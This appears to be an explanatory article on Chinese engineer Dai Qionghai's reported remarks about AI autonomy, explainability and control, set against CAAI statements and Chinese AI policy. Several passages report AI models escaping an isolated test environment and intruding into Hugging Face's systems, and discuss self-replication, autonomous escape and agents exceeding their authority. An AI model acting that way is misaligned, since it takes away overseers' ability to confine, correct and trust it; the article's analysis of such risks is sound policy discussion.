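# Dai Qionghai's public remarks on AI safety, ethics and risk

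## Who Dai Qionghai is and where he has spoken about AI

Dai Qionghai (戴琼海) is a Chinese engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing who designs cameras, microscopes and optical computing hardware. He is also president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), China's national learned society for the field. He has given several speeches on where AI is heading, and a small part of his reported remarks concerns human control of AI systems and the difficulty of explaining how those systems work. CAAI also helped draft a joint statement on AI, published in 2026, but that is the association's text rather than a speech by Dai.

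### Career and research

Dai was born in Shanghai in December 1964. He earned a degree in mathematics at Shaanxi Normal University and began work as an engineer at a steelworks in Xinjiang in 1987. He finished a doctorate in engineering at China's Northeastern University in 1996 and moved to Tsinghua University as a postdoctoral researcher the following year. He became an associate professor there in 1999 and a full professor in 2005, according to *DAI Qionghai*, an undated Tsinghua staff profile.

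Dai's main fields are stereo vision and computational photography, according to Tsinghua University's short official biography, *戴琼海院士简介*. Stereo vision recovers depth by comparing views of a scene from different positions, much as a person does with two eyes. In computational photography, a camera records light in a form that may not look like a picture, and an algorithm reconstructs the image from it. Dai won the first prize of the National Technical Invention Award in 2012 for work on reconstructing and displaying 3D video.

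Much of his later work applies these methods to living tissue. He built what Tsinghua University describes as the world's first gigapixel fluorescence microscope, which records the activity of nerve cells across a mammal's whole cortex in enough detail to show structures smaller than a cell. Tsinghua links this work to AI in a Chinese-language profile, saying that better imaging instruments would show how the brain perceives and computes, and that those findings would give AI researchers new ideas. His laboratory is also connected to AI through hardware. It develops chips that compute partly with light, which Dai expects to use far less energy than electronic ones.

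NYU Shanghai's *戴琼海简介* (2026), a speaker's biography, lists Dai as dean of Tsinghua's School of Information Science and Technology, director of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, and president of CAAI. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's *Qionghai Dai* (2024) also lists him as director of Tsinghua's Institute of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. His only university post related to governance is as a chief scientist at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, though the research interests on his profile there are all in imaging, vision and 3D video, and none of the selected publications deals with governance.

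In November 2017 Dai became a member, or "academician", of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is under the State Council (China's cabinet) and advises the government on plans and policy. The State Council appointed him as a counsellor in July 2020.

It is unclear when Dai was elected president of CAAI, but he was in office by 25 July 2020, when he opened the association's conference in Hangzhou; Tsinghua University's news item on the event gives him the title. He still held the post in 2026, according to NYU Shanghai's biography from March of that year and a call for papers published on NetEase, *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*. The call is for a CAAI conference in Chongqing from 30 October to 1 November 2026, and it lists Dai as president and the computer scientist Li Deyi as honorary president. Organisers issue such calls months ahead, so this is good evidence for most of 2026 and slightly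 weaker evidence for the end of the year. English-language reports use both "president" and "chairman" to translate the same Chinese title, *lishizhang* (理事长).

### A learned society and its relation to the state

CAAI is a learned society that holds conferences, publishes journals and elects members under its own charter. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association* (2022) describes one election, in which existing members nominated candidates, who then went through two rounds of committee review and a vote. Dai edits the association's *Journal of Intelligent Systems*. Harbin Engineering University's *Leading Experts Collaborate to Elevate the Journal of Intelligent Systems* (2025) reports that at an editorial board meeting in Beijing, he urged the editors to publish high-impact research and raise the journal's international standing.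 CAAI also has an AI ethics committee, which co-hosted the Hangzhou forum that the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes.

CAAI is not a regulator and cannot issue binding rules or penalise companies, but it lacks the independence from the state that a British or American society would expect. National societies in China register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and work under a supervising body. CAAI's supervising body is the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which is the umbrella organisation of the country's scientific societies and works under the leadership of the Communist Party.

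CAAI's ties to government show in its routine activities. The government of Yuhang District in Hangzhou co-hosted its 2020 conference, and a vice governor of Zhejiang Province and the mayor of Hangzhou attended the opening. The association's journal has received money from the National Natural Science Foundation of China five times and an award from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

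No ministry has to act on a speech by CAAI's president, and it would be a mistake to quote Dai as a source for what the Chinese government intends. But when he speaks as head of a CAST society at CAST's own annual meeting, he has reason to stay within national policy, and some of his phrasing, for instance on China's competitive position, is close to official language. It is hard to tell from a news report how much of that he believes and how much he says to suit the occasion. The technical parts of his speeches are easier to attribute to him personally, because he repeatedly discusses brain science, imaging and new computing hardware, which his own laboratory works on.

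### Safety, control and trust in Chinese usage

Translation adds a difficulty, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (no accidents) and security (no attacks, and no threats to the state). *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on the governance of AI *anquan* by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), uses the word for AI, computer networks and data. An English translator would normally write "AI safety" but "network security" and "data security". CAICT treats the three as related problems and considers AI the hardest because its risks are more varied, defences are still exploratory and testing is more difficult.

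A Chinese speaker who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that behaves badly by itself, a model that hackers have broken into, or a technology that endangers public order. Readers can tell which only from the context, which short press paraphrases often leave out.

The words "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) and "trustworthy" (*kexin*, 可信) constantly appear beside it. A controllable system is one that people can direct, correct and stop. A trustworthy system is one whose behaviour people have good reason to rely on, because someone has tested it or can explain it. Chinese official texts often combine the two terms. Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), an article on China's measures for the ethical review of AI, lists "controllable and trustworthy" as one of five points for reviewers to examine, along with fairness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility,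 and staff qualifications.

Controllability and trustworthiness are still different properties. A driver can switch off a lane-keeping system that misreads road markings, so the system is controllable but hardly trustworthy. A program that has passed years of tests may deserve trust in its ordinary work even if its operators cannot interrupt it. The difference matters for Dai because a remark that today's AI depends on people is about control, while one that nobody can explain how it works is about the grounds for trust.

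### The speeches and how they survive

Usable reports exist for three of Dai's public speeches on AI. China Daily reported the 2025 speech in *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025). Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, reported the 2023 speech in *算法创新算力突围孕育 新范式* (2023), an article on computing power as the bottleneck of AI. No full transcript of any of the three speeches has been found.

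| Date | Event and organiser | Kind of speech and subject | Reported by | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2020 | Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference, Hangzhou; CAAI and the Yuhang District government | Opening speech on AI and earlier industrial revolutions; keynote on algorithms, computing power and human–AI interaction | Tsinghua University, using text from a CAAI account | Paraphrase and one quoted sentence, in English |
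| 7 July 2023 | World AI Conference, Shanghai; a forum on the opportunities and risks of general-purpose AI (host of the forum unclear) | Talk on computing power, optical chips and brain-inspired AI | Wenhui Daily | Paraphrase and one quoted sentence, in Chinese |
| 6 July 2025 | 27th annual meeting of CAST, Beijing; CAST | Keynote on the progress and limits of current AI | China Daily | Paraphrase and three quoted passages, in English |

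The Hangzhou account is the least independent. Its text comes from the "CAAI member center", which belongs to the association Dai leads, and it praises his "profound and unique thoughts" on AI. There is no reason to doubt that he covered the topics it lists, since an association has little motive to misreport its own president. But nobody from outside chose what to record, and a critical or awkward aside would probably have been left out. After the quoted sentence, the account also makes general statements about what "we" need to do, without marking where Dai's argument ends and the writer's summary begins.

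A newspaper reporter wrote an article about the Beijing keynote, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering reposted it on its English website. It is the most useful of the three on safety, but it only paraphrases Dai's remarks on whether AI will replace people and on the difficulty of explaining deep learning. It quotes him directly on the growth in users of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on perception as the starting point of AI, and on neuroscience's need for better microscopes. Dai presumably spoke in Chinese, so even the quotations are likely to be translations. The article also covers two other speakers, and its passage on deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound made with AI) reports remarks by one of them, the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun.

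Dai's remarks at the Shanghai forum, as reported by Wenhui Daily, were mostly about hardware, although the forum's title included the word "risk". He called computing power the greatest bottleneck for AI and predicted that chips combining light and electronics would make computation thousands of times faster and a million times more energy-efficient. In the one sentence the newspaper quotes, he says such chips would cut the energy needed by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, from a tonne of coal to a gram. A tonne is a million grams, so the two efficiency figures agree, but both are forecasts by a researcher who develops chips of this kind. The article's warnings about electricity use and carbon emissions are not attributed to Dai.

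No remarks by Dai on AI safety have been found from the World AI Conference or from the China National Computer Congress (CNCC), the annual meeting of the China Computer Federation. The lack of any in Wenhui Daily's coverage is weak evidence that he made none at the Shanghai forum. On the same page, the paper printed remarks by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, on giving AI systems goals that would keep them from deceiving or dominating people, so it had room for the subject, but it may still have left out something Dai said. The lack of reported remarks from CNCC is hardly evidence at all, because the press covers few of its forums. Harbin Engineering University's *Preview* (2025) counts 154 thematic forums at that year's congress alone.

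Dai's other public appearances add nothing on AI risk. He has lectured at least twice on "meta-imaging", his name for a family of methods meant to work at every scale from cells to galaxies. Nankai University published the abstract of a 2023 lecture, and NYU Shanghai published the abstract of another in 2026. Both are about instruments. The *People's Daily Overseas Edition* published a profile of his laboratory, which Tsinghua University reposted in part. The profile emphasizes eighty-hour weeks and the messages Dai sends his students at four in the morning.

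None of the remarks attributed to Dai in the three speech reports contains the words "safety" or "security", or *anquan* in the Chinese report. Readers have to infer his views on the subject from what he said about the abilities and limits of AI systems, mainly in Hangzhou in 2020 and in Beijing in 2025.

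## Human control and explainability: what Dai says current AI can and cannot do

Dai gave his Hangzhou and Beijing speeches five years apart, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in both he said that current AI falls well short of human intelligence. He treated the shortfall as a set of research problems in 2020, and in 2025 he also used it to play down the worry that AI will take over human work.

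### Hangzhou, July 2020

In his opening speech, Dai said that steam and electricity had increased what people could produce, that computers and the internet had turned the world into a "global village", and that AI would now change society in unprecedented ways. Tsinghua University's account of the speech mentions "industrial disruption" but not who might lose from it.

In the keynote he said that deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple calculations, had made important advances but needed so much computing power that researchers should look for new kinds of computing. He said existing systems did well at particular tasks but were still far from human cognition, and that brain science might help close the gap. According to the account, intelligence needs an "AI body" that can interact with its surroundings and with people, because it does not develop in a static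 "brain".

The account calls the Turing test outdated because AI now covers much more than conversation. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The account describes developing new testing methods as a crucial task for the future but does not propose any.

None of these remarks is about risk. The one on testing comes closest, since a good test is one reason to trust a system, but the account presents testing as a way to measure how intelligent AI has become. A safety test would need to check other things, such as how the system fails and whether an operator can stop it.

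By his 2023 Shanghai talk, Dai rated the technology more highly. Wenhui Daily reported him as saying that large models showed "emergence", meaning abilities that appear only once a system is big enough, and that they could understand content and solve scientific problems. He still thought AI centred on cognition was about ten years from starting.

### Beijing, July 2025

Most of the Beijing keynote, as Li Menghan reported it in China Daily, was again about development. Dai called AI a crucial strategic technology and said the field was moving from "horizontal to vertical development", which Li explains as a focus on more mature technologies that would strengthen China's competitive position. He also discussed the growth of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the need for better microscopes, and the cameras and laser rangefinders that robots and driverless cars depend on.

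Two sentences, totaling fewer than fifty words, are about control or trust. In them, Dai dismisses concerns about AI replacing human tasks and says that deep learning models are hard to explain. A reporter chooses what to print, so the length of this material is only a rough guide to how much time Dai spent on these topics.

He also showed a video of a humanoid robot that could turn a somersault and climb mountains but failed to put objects on a table when obstacles were in the way. Dai connected this with the origins of computer vision, which was inspired by the visual system of cats rather than people. In his view, that is why it can locate and identify things but struggles with more complex problems. The history is a weak explanation, since engineers can develop a method far beyond whatever first inspired it. The video is more useful, because it shows that anyone who had tested the robot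 only on acrobatics would have badly overrated it.

### The argument from lack of autonomy

Dai's reason for dismissing the worry about replacement takes up one sentence in China Daily, all of it paraphrase. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Current large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, cannot make decisions autonomously. The reporter attributes this to Dai.
2. These models rely heavily on human input. The reporter attributes this to him as well.
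3. A system with those two limits cannot replace people in their tasks. The article does not state this, but the conclusion does not follow without it.
4. Concern about AI replacing human tasks is therefore misplaced. "Dismissed" is the reporter's word, and Dai may have put the point more mildly.

Dai was answering a worry about work. Nothing in the article suggests that he was also dismissing fears of AI that people cannot stop, and it would be wrong to quote the sentence as if he were. The sentence is relevant to control only because the reason he gave was about autonomy.

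"Decide autonomously" can mean at least three things: that a system sets its own goals, that it chooses the steps towards a goal somebody else has set, or that it works for long periods with nobody watching. A satellite navigation program chooses the route but not the destination, and a factory robot can run unwatched all night while repeating one fixed movement.

Dai's claim about autonomy is strongest if he meant that models do not set their own goals, because people give today's models their tasks. But a machine can replace a worker without setting its own goals, as automatic lifts replaced lift operators. More complicated work does require a system to choose its own steps, and an employer saves little if someone has to supervise each one. So the claim supports Dai's conclusion only if he meant that models could not choose steps well or work unsupervised.

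Relying on human input does not distinguish machines from people either, since a freelance designer depends on a client's brief and can still do the job.

### What happened to the factual premise

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has since measured how well AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out a series of actions, handle whole projects. It used 240 projects, most of them from professionals on freelance platforms, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent received the written brief and the necessary files, and produced its own version. Human evaluators compared it with the professional's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

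In October 2025, three months after Dai's speech, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. This suggests that he described the systems of the time fairly. They could attempt a project without help, but they nearly always did it badly.

A model that Anthropic released in November 2026 has since far exceeded that result, scoring 41.3% on the same index according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, 2.5% would be about six projects and 41.3% about 95. The increase was recent, as the previous version of the model scored 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Anthropic found that the new model could work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

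A person wrote the brief for every one of these projects, so the systems still relied on human input in the literal sense. But they replaced human work in about two projects out of five, which is direct evidence against the unstated step in Dai's argument. The results also mean that "cannot autonomously make decisions" is no longer true of the best systems, if it refers to choosing steps or working unsupervised.

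The index gives Dai some support. The best agent still failed on most projects, and Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and any project that required contact with other people, which makes up much of many jobs. A high score therefore shows that AI can take over many self-contained commissions, but not that it can replace an employee. There is less evidence on robots. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics benchmark that Anthropic ran in simulation, against 27.6% for its predecessor, but a simulation does not show whether a physical robot could now manage Dai's cluttered table.

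### A reply on Dai's behalf

Dai could fairly answer that he was describing "current" models in July 2025 and that his description was accurate. But his reassurance stopped applying when the models improved, and a listener in Beijing who took it as career advice could have relied on it for little more than a year.

A better reply is that execution is only part of a task. Somebody also has to decide what is worth doing, notice when the result is wrong and answer for the consequences. He Jifeng, a software scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took this position in October 2026, saying that the depth, limits and quality of everything AI produces depend on how deeply people understand the subject. 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), a news report on his remarks, names three abilities people will need: defining problems, verifying output and making moral judgements. If Dai meant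 something similar by "human input", better benchmark scores do not refute him.

This reply preserves the premise but weakens the conclusion. It shows that some people remain necessary, but not how many. A studio that employed ten designers might keep two to write briefs and check results, and lay off the other eight.

Some of Dai's peers have also moved away from seeing AI as a tool that only follows orders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, said in July 2026 that people and AI were becoming members of a team rather than user and tool, according to China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026). Official language has stayed closer to the older view. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for AI to be a "trusted tool" that always remains under human control.

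### Why explanation matters for control

Dai said deep learning is hard to explain because the models are complex and nonlinear. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as 3*x* + 2*y*. Raising *x* by one adds three whatever the value of *y*, so each input's contribution is easy to see.

Deep networks include steps that break this rule. A common one replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose a unit computes *x* + *y* − 1 and then applies that step. If *y* is 0, raising *x* from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the output is zero both times. If *y* is 1, the same change in *x* raises the output from 0 to 1. How much *x* matters therefore depends on *y*. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and each layer feeds the next, so it has far more of these dependencies than a person can trace by hand.

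China Daily places this remark directly after the one about human input and joins them with "furthermore". Telling an AI system what to do is not enough to control it, although the two remarks together may suggest that AI is opaque but still under control because people give it instructions. The article does not attribute that inference to Dai. A system may not carry out instructions as intended, and someone has to notice a mistake before correcting it. For example, a bank clerk can instruct a program to score a loan applicant and get a score back, but giving the instruction won't show the clerk whether the program has learned to mark down everyone from a certain district.

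Operators can still control an opaque system to a useful degree by limiting what it can access, checking its results and cutting its power, all without understanding how it works. But they need evidence from testing to know which limits are necessary. Dai's 2020 call for better tests would therefore be a sensible answer to the problem he described in 2025, though no report shows him connecting the two.

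A more charitable reading of "furthermore" is that Dai was giving a second reason for keeping people involved, because nobody should leave decisions to a model whose answers nobody can explain. That would make the two remarks consistent, but it would also turn a factual claim into a recommendation, since a company can hand decisions to a system it does not understand, and some will if it saves money.

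Chinese scholars still described the problem as unsolved in 2026. At CAST's annual meeting that July, a year after Dai's keynote, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping said that the "black box" character of generative AI had become more serious now that agents could act on its output. He expected safety problems in production to become routine and responsibility to become harder to assign (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*). Fudan University's *放心与放大* (2026), a report for that year's World AI Conference, argues that opacity will not fade as models become more capable and that more general systems will magnify it. Both are expert judgements, not measurements of how much of a model's behaviour researchers can now explain.

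The same article by Zhao and colleagues says OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of an isolated environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The episode shows that a system can depend on people for its task and still act outside their control, though it does not prove that the models had goals of their own.

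### Wu Hequan and Zeng Yi

Wu Hequan, who like Dai is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has a similar view of language models. In a 2026 China Daily interview, *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence*, he says that they produce statistically likely text and lack real understanding of the physical world. He treats the autonomy of agents, which can use outside tools and learn from repeated attempts, as a fact that people have to manage. An agent may exceed its authority or act without approval, and it may then be very difficult to decide who is liable, because the fault could lie in the model's training, a tool, the agent's memory or a vague instruction.

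He recommends giving an agent wide permission for simple queries and setting strict limits where money or private data is involved. It should start with low-risk tasks and gain authority gradually. Users can require it to propose a plan and wait for a person to make the final decision. These measures would work even on a system that nobody can explain, because they restrict its actions and don't require knowing the reasons for them. Wu also wants a record of everything an agent does, including how it reached its decisions. Software can reliably log every action, but a record of a model's reasons is only as good as the available methods for explaining the model.

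Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, connects explanation to control, which Dai does not do in his reported remarks. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng says that many of the thoughts and actions of a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect, would probably be incomprehensible to humans and "therefore less controllable". He wants developers to put safety first even where safeguards might reduce a model's abilities, and to slow down rather than risk an irreversible mistake. He also doubts that the current method of teaching models human values, training them on people's ratings of their answers, would work on a superintelligence.

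Dai was discussing the language models of 2025 and has no reported remarks on superintelligence, so he and Zeng do not directly contradict each other. They differ more clearly in what they conclude from the limits of present systems. At the CAST meeting in July 2026, Zeng said that a model's behaviour reflects statistical patterns in its training text and that it has not formed human values of its own. This is close to Dai's point about autonomy, but Zeng saw a danger in it because users can lead a model that lacks proper safeguards into aggressive output. His team had catalogued 176 patterns of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. Zeng concluded that many risks have yet to surface, though the count would also fit if the models lack most of those behaviours.

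## Misuse, data security and ethical norms: Dai, his association and the Chinese government

Chinese policy documents on AI discuss at length fraud, leaked data, disinformation and systems that escape control. Dai's reported speeches barely mention these dangers. CAAI has addressed them twice, first through an ethics committee and then in the 2026 joint statement. The government has published general principles and binding rules.

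### CAAI's ethics committee

In 2018 Chen Xiaoping, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, took on the job of setting up a Professional Committee for AI Ethics within CAAI and drafting guidelines. Xinhua's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019) describes his three-level plan. The top level was the basic mission of AI, which would stay the same for a long time. The second was ethical rules that followed from the mission, and the third was compulsory codes for particular uses, such as product standards and industry regulation.

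In an invented example, the mission might be to improve people's lives, a rule might forbid machines to deceive the people they serve, and a product standard might require a care robot to introduce itself as a robot. Only the product standard, the lowest level, would bind a company, and CAAI cannot impose one by itself.

Chen wanted the mission to be about maximising benefits as well as restraining harm. He asked how AI could help with an ageing population and unevenly distributed resources, and how society should weigh more efficient production against the harm to people who lose their jobs.

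The committee is older than Dai's presidency, so its existence is not evidence of his own priorities. Li Deyi still headed CAAI in May 2019, when he told a conference in Nanjing that he had great expectations of the committee, so Dai must have taken over between then and July 2020. It is unclear whether CAAI ever adopted the guidelines. At its Hangzhou forum with the Berggruen Institute, participants discussed how to put widely accepted principles such as privacy, safety and transparency into practice.

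### The joint statement of April 2026

Sixteen organisations issued the *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* on Monday 13 April 2026. The date comes from Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), which CAST carries on its English website. The Chinese text probably appeared first on CAST's news channel, since the China Association of Children's Science Instructors credited that channel when it reposted the statement the same afternoon. A Hangzhou business federation later posted the full text in Chinese and English on NetEase.

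According to the federation's introduction, CAST organised the work and "CAAI and others" drafted the text. CAAI may have taken the lead, although it comes ninth in the list of drafters at the end. The other drafters include societies for computing, automation, cryptography and journal editing, as well as three international bodies.

There is no evidence that Dai was personally involved in the statement. It names no individuals, and the expert Xinhua quotes on it is Liang Zheng, director of Tsinghua's AI governance research centre. Dai presumably knew what his association was endorsing, but that is not enough reason to quote the statement as his opinion.

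The statement's five parts cover public benefit, safety, fairness between countries, international exchange and communication with the public. Much of it is about access to science. A few weeks earlier, CAST and several societies had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference, which had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. That dispute may explain why the drafters condemn "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles" so strongly. Most of the discussion of risk is in the second part, which makes *anquan* the "baseline requirement" for AI research and governance.

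### Misuse and deepfakes

No remarks by Dai on deepfakes, fraud or disinformation have been found. In China Daily's report of the July 2025 meeting, the comments on deepfakes and data privacy come from the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun, not Dai. She said cryptography could help protect private data in AI, and that "provable security mechanisms" could combat deepfakes and establish whether images and videos were authentic.

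A cryptographic scheme is provably secure if its designers can show that anyone who broke it could solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. China Daily does not specify which mechanism Wang had in mind. He may have meant a digital signature, in which a camera computes a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

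A valid signature shows that the file came from a device holding the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a fake on a screen. A missing signature proves little either, because most genuine pictures have none.

The Chinese government relies on labels instead. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They generally require AI services to add a label that people can see or hear, and a second, hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. The measures forbid anyone to remove or forge labels, but a fraudster who runs a freely available model on his own computer can ignore the rules. Signatures work without the forger's cooperation, but honest photographers and camera makers have to adopt them,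 and that is a slow process.

In its diplomatic texts, the Chinese government treats misuse partly as a matter of sovereignty. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, launched in October 2023, it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In the Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, it also calls for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and for caution in military uses. The 16 societies, writing for researchers, listed only "algorithmic abuse", disinformation and the manipulation of models, and did not define these terms.

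### Data security

Dai has no known remarks on data security either. He spoke in Beijing about how machines perceive their surroundings through sensors, which turn information from the physical world into digital form. The report of those remarks includes nothing about who may keep the recordings or for what purpose.

The joint statement asks researchers to keep their data secure, get it from lawful sources, and respect intellectual property and personal information. Companies in China already have similar duties under the 2021 Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, also require providers to train their models on lawfully obtained data.

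The interim measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A university laboratory that trains a model for its own experiments is therefore exempt, but the two laws still apply to it. The societies' appeal also covers such laboratories, but it carries no penalties.

The government's most recent general position is in 央视新闻's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of the chair's statement from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. One sentence calls for data to be "manageable, controllable and traceable", to flow in an orderly way and to be used efficiently. Traceability can help a company find the source of a leak, but it also makes it easier for an authority to see who holds what data. The statement does not distinguish between these two uses.

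### Ethics review

In an ethics review, a committee examines a project before and during the work and can ask for changes. Hospitals have long used such committees for research on patients. The joint statement proposes extending the practice to the whole life cycle of AI research and making it standardised and routine. Dai is not known to have commented on the idea.

Chinese policy on the subject began with general ethical norms for "new-generation AI", which a national expert committee on AI governance published in September 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology's announcement lists six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. The committee also set 18 specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

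Binding procedures followed in December 2023, when general measures for the ethical review of science and technology took effect. They require a second review by outside experts for certain kinds of project, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. The government was therefore treating autonomy in some machines as a reason for extra scrutiny more than a year before Dai told his Beijing audience that language models could not make decisions autonomously. The two positions are compatible, since a narrow control system can have autonomy that a chatbot lacks.

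In October 2025, Xinmin Evening News described a further set of measures, then still a draft, that applied only to AI. Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own work, and those with the means should set up a committee of experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. The committee would advise on risk assessments, follow projects from start to finish and train staff. Developers would also have to keep logs of their data, algorithms, models and systems so that investigators could trace a failure to the stage at fault and the person responsible.

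Dai's remark that deep learning is hard to explain bears on that last requirement. If a hospital's model misses a tumour, the logs may record which version was running, who approved it and what data it was trained on. But they may not show why the model classified the scan as healthy, and without that explanation an investigator may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the data, the design or neither. Good logs help narrow down the cause, but in some cases it will still be unclear who is to blame.

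Another, more ordinary weakness is that a committee appointed by a company has to be willing to delay that company's products. Outside experts help with that, but according to the newspaper, the draft starts with self-review.

### Loss of control

The joint statement first lists "immediate" risks such as disinformation and leaks of private data. It then names loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape as "potential systemic risks". Self-replication is when an AI system copies itself to other computers, and autonomous escape is when it gets out of the environment its operators have confined it to. The two together would be especially serious, because switching off the original machine would no longer stop the system.

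The drafters want researchers to develop ways to assess, monitor and give early warning of these risks, but they propose no test or threshold. Their division between immediate and potential risks also soon became outdated. By July OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, a limited form of escape.

The Chinese and English versions differ slightly on the main principle. The English version requires AI to always remain "under human control", while the Chinese version requires technological development to stay within a range that humans *can* control. Taken literally, the Chinese wording is stricter, because a laboratory could violate it by building something uncontrollable even if nobody had yet lost control of it. But the English phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy, so the difference may only reflect a translator's habit.

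The government has used that formula since the 2023 initiative, which also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, again calls for explainability and for more investment in safety technology. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control (王 and 杨, 2026, *习近平出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话*, Xinhua).

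The chair's statement from the same conference is more concrete. It calls on the world's leading AI companies to develop their systems prudently, add guardrails to large models and deploy the most advanced ones safely. It warns of threats to finance, electricity, communications and transport. It also calls for defined limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and for a record of their actions. The statement does not bind the companies, many of which are American, but it shows which dangers the hosts were willing to name.

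None of Dai's reported remarks is about losing control of an AI system. The nearest is his point about human input.

### Development and security

Nearly every Chinese text on AI contains the formula "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (中国网信网, 2023) includes it among the opening principles. The 16 societies repeat it in their preamble, and Xi used it in a July 2026 speech to describe China's own policy. The word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means "safety". In the same speech, Xi objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others, which is as much a complaint about foreign restrictions on China as a view about AI.

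As a statement of aims, the formula rules out both building AI with no regard for harm and stopping it altogether. Some Chinese legal scholars go further and want it to be the central aim of an AI law. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, treat safety and development as a "dialectical unity", meaning that each depends on the other. This view has some merit, because people will not use a medical system they distrust, and a country with no AI industry will have few experts able to test AI.

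But the two aims sometimes conflict. A company may have a model ready for release while its evaluators want three more months to find out whether it can copy itself to other machines, and a competitor plans to launch next week. Equal emphasis on both aims does not settle whether the company should wait, who should decide, or whether the evaluators have to prove danger before the company has to prove safety. Premier Li Qiang came close to admitting this at the World AI Conference in July 2025, when he said that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance the two. His speech a year earlier, covered in China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), concentrated on international cooperation and the benefits of AI for global development.

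The word "baseline" in the joint statement suggests a stricter rule than giving safety and development equal weight. Aims with equal weight can be traded against each other, but no gain in development can justify going below a safety baseline. The drafters use both ideas without explaining how they fit together. They could be reconciled by setting a minimum level of safety and allowing trade-offs above it, but the statement doesn't specify what that minimum would be.

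In practice the government settles such conflicts rule by rule. It made labels compulsory even though they cost companies money, but it favoured research by exempting unreleased models from the interim measures. Its officials also still promote the industry while regulating it. Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development in its plan for 2026–30 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

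### How Dai's words compare with the official line

Dai is closest to official language when he talks about development. In a speech in Shenzhen, reported in September 2026, he said that a "new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" was speeding up. The same Chinese phrase appears in Xi's July speech and in the first sentence of the joint statement. Dai added that a technology's vitality depends on whether it can "solve real problems and create real value". *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行* (孙, 2026) mentions safety governance once, attributing the remark to an industry ministry official, and attributes nothing on the subject to Dai. His Beijing remark about China's competitive position fits the same pattern.

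Dai's claim about control is narrower than the government's and of a different kind. The official texts require people to keep control of AI, a duty that only becomes more important as systems grow more capable. Dai described what the models of 2025 could do, and that description can go out of date.

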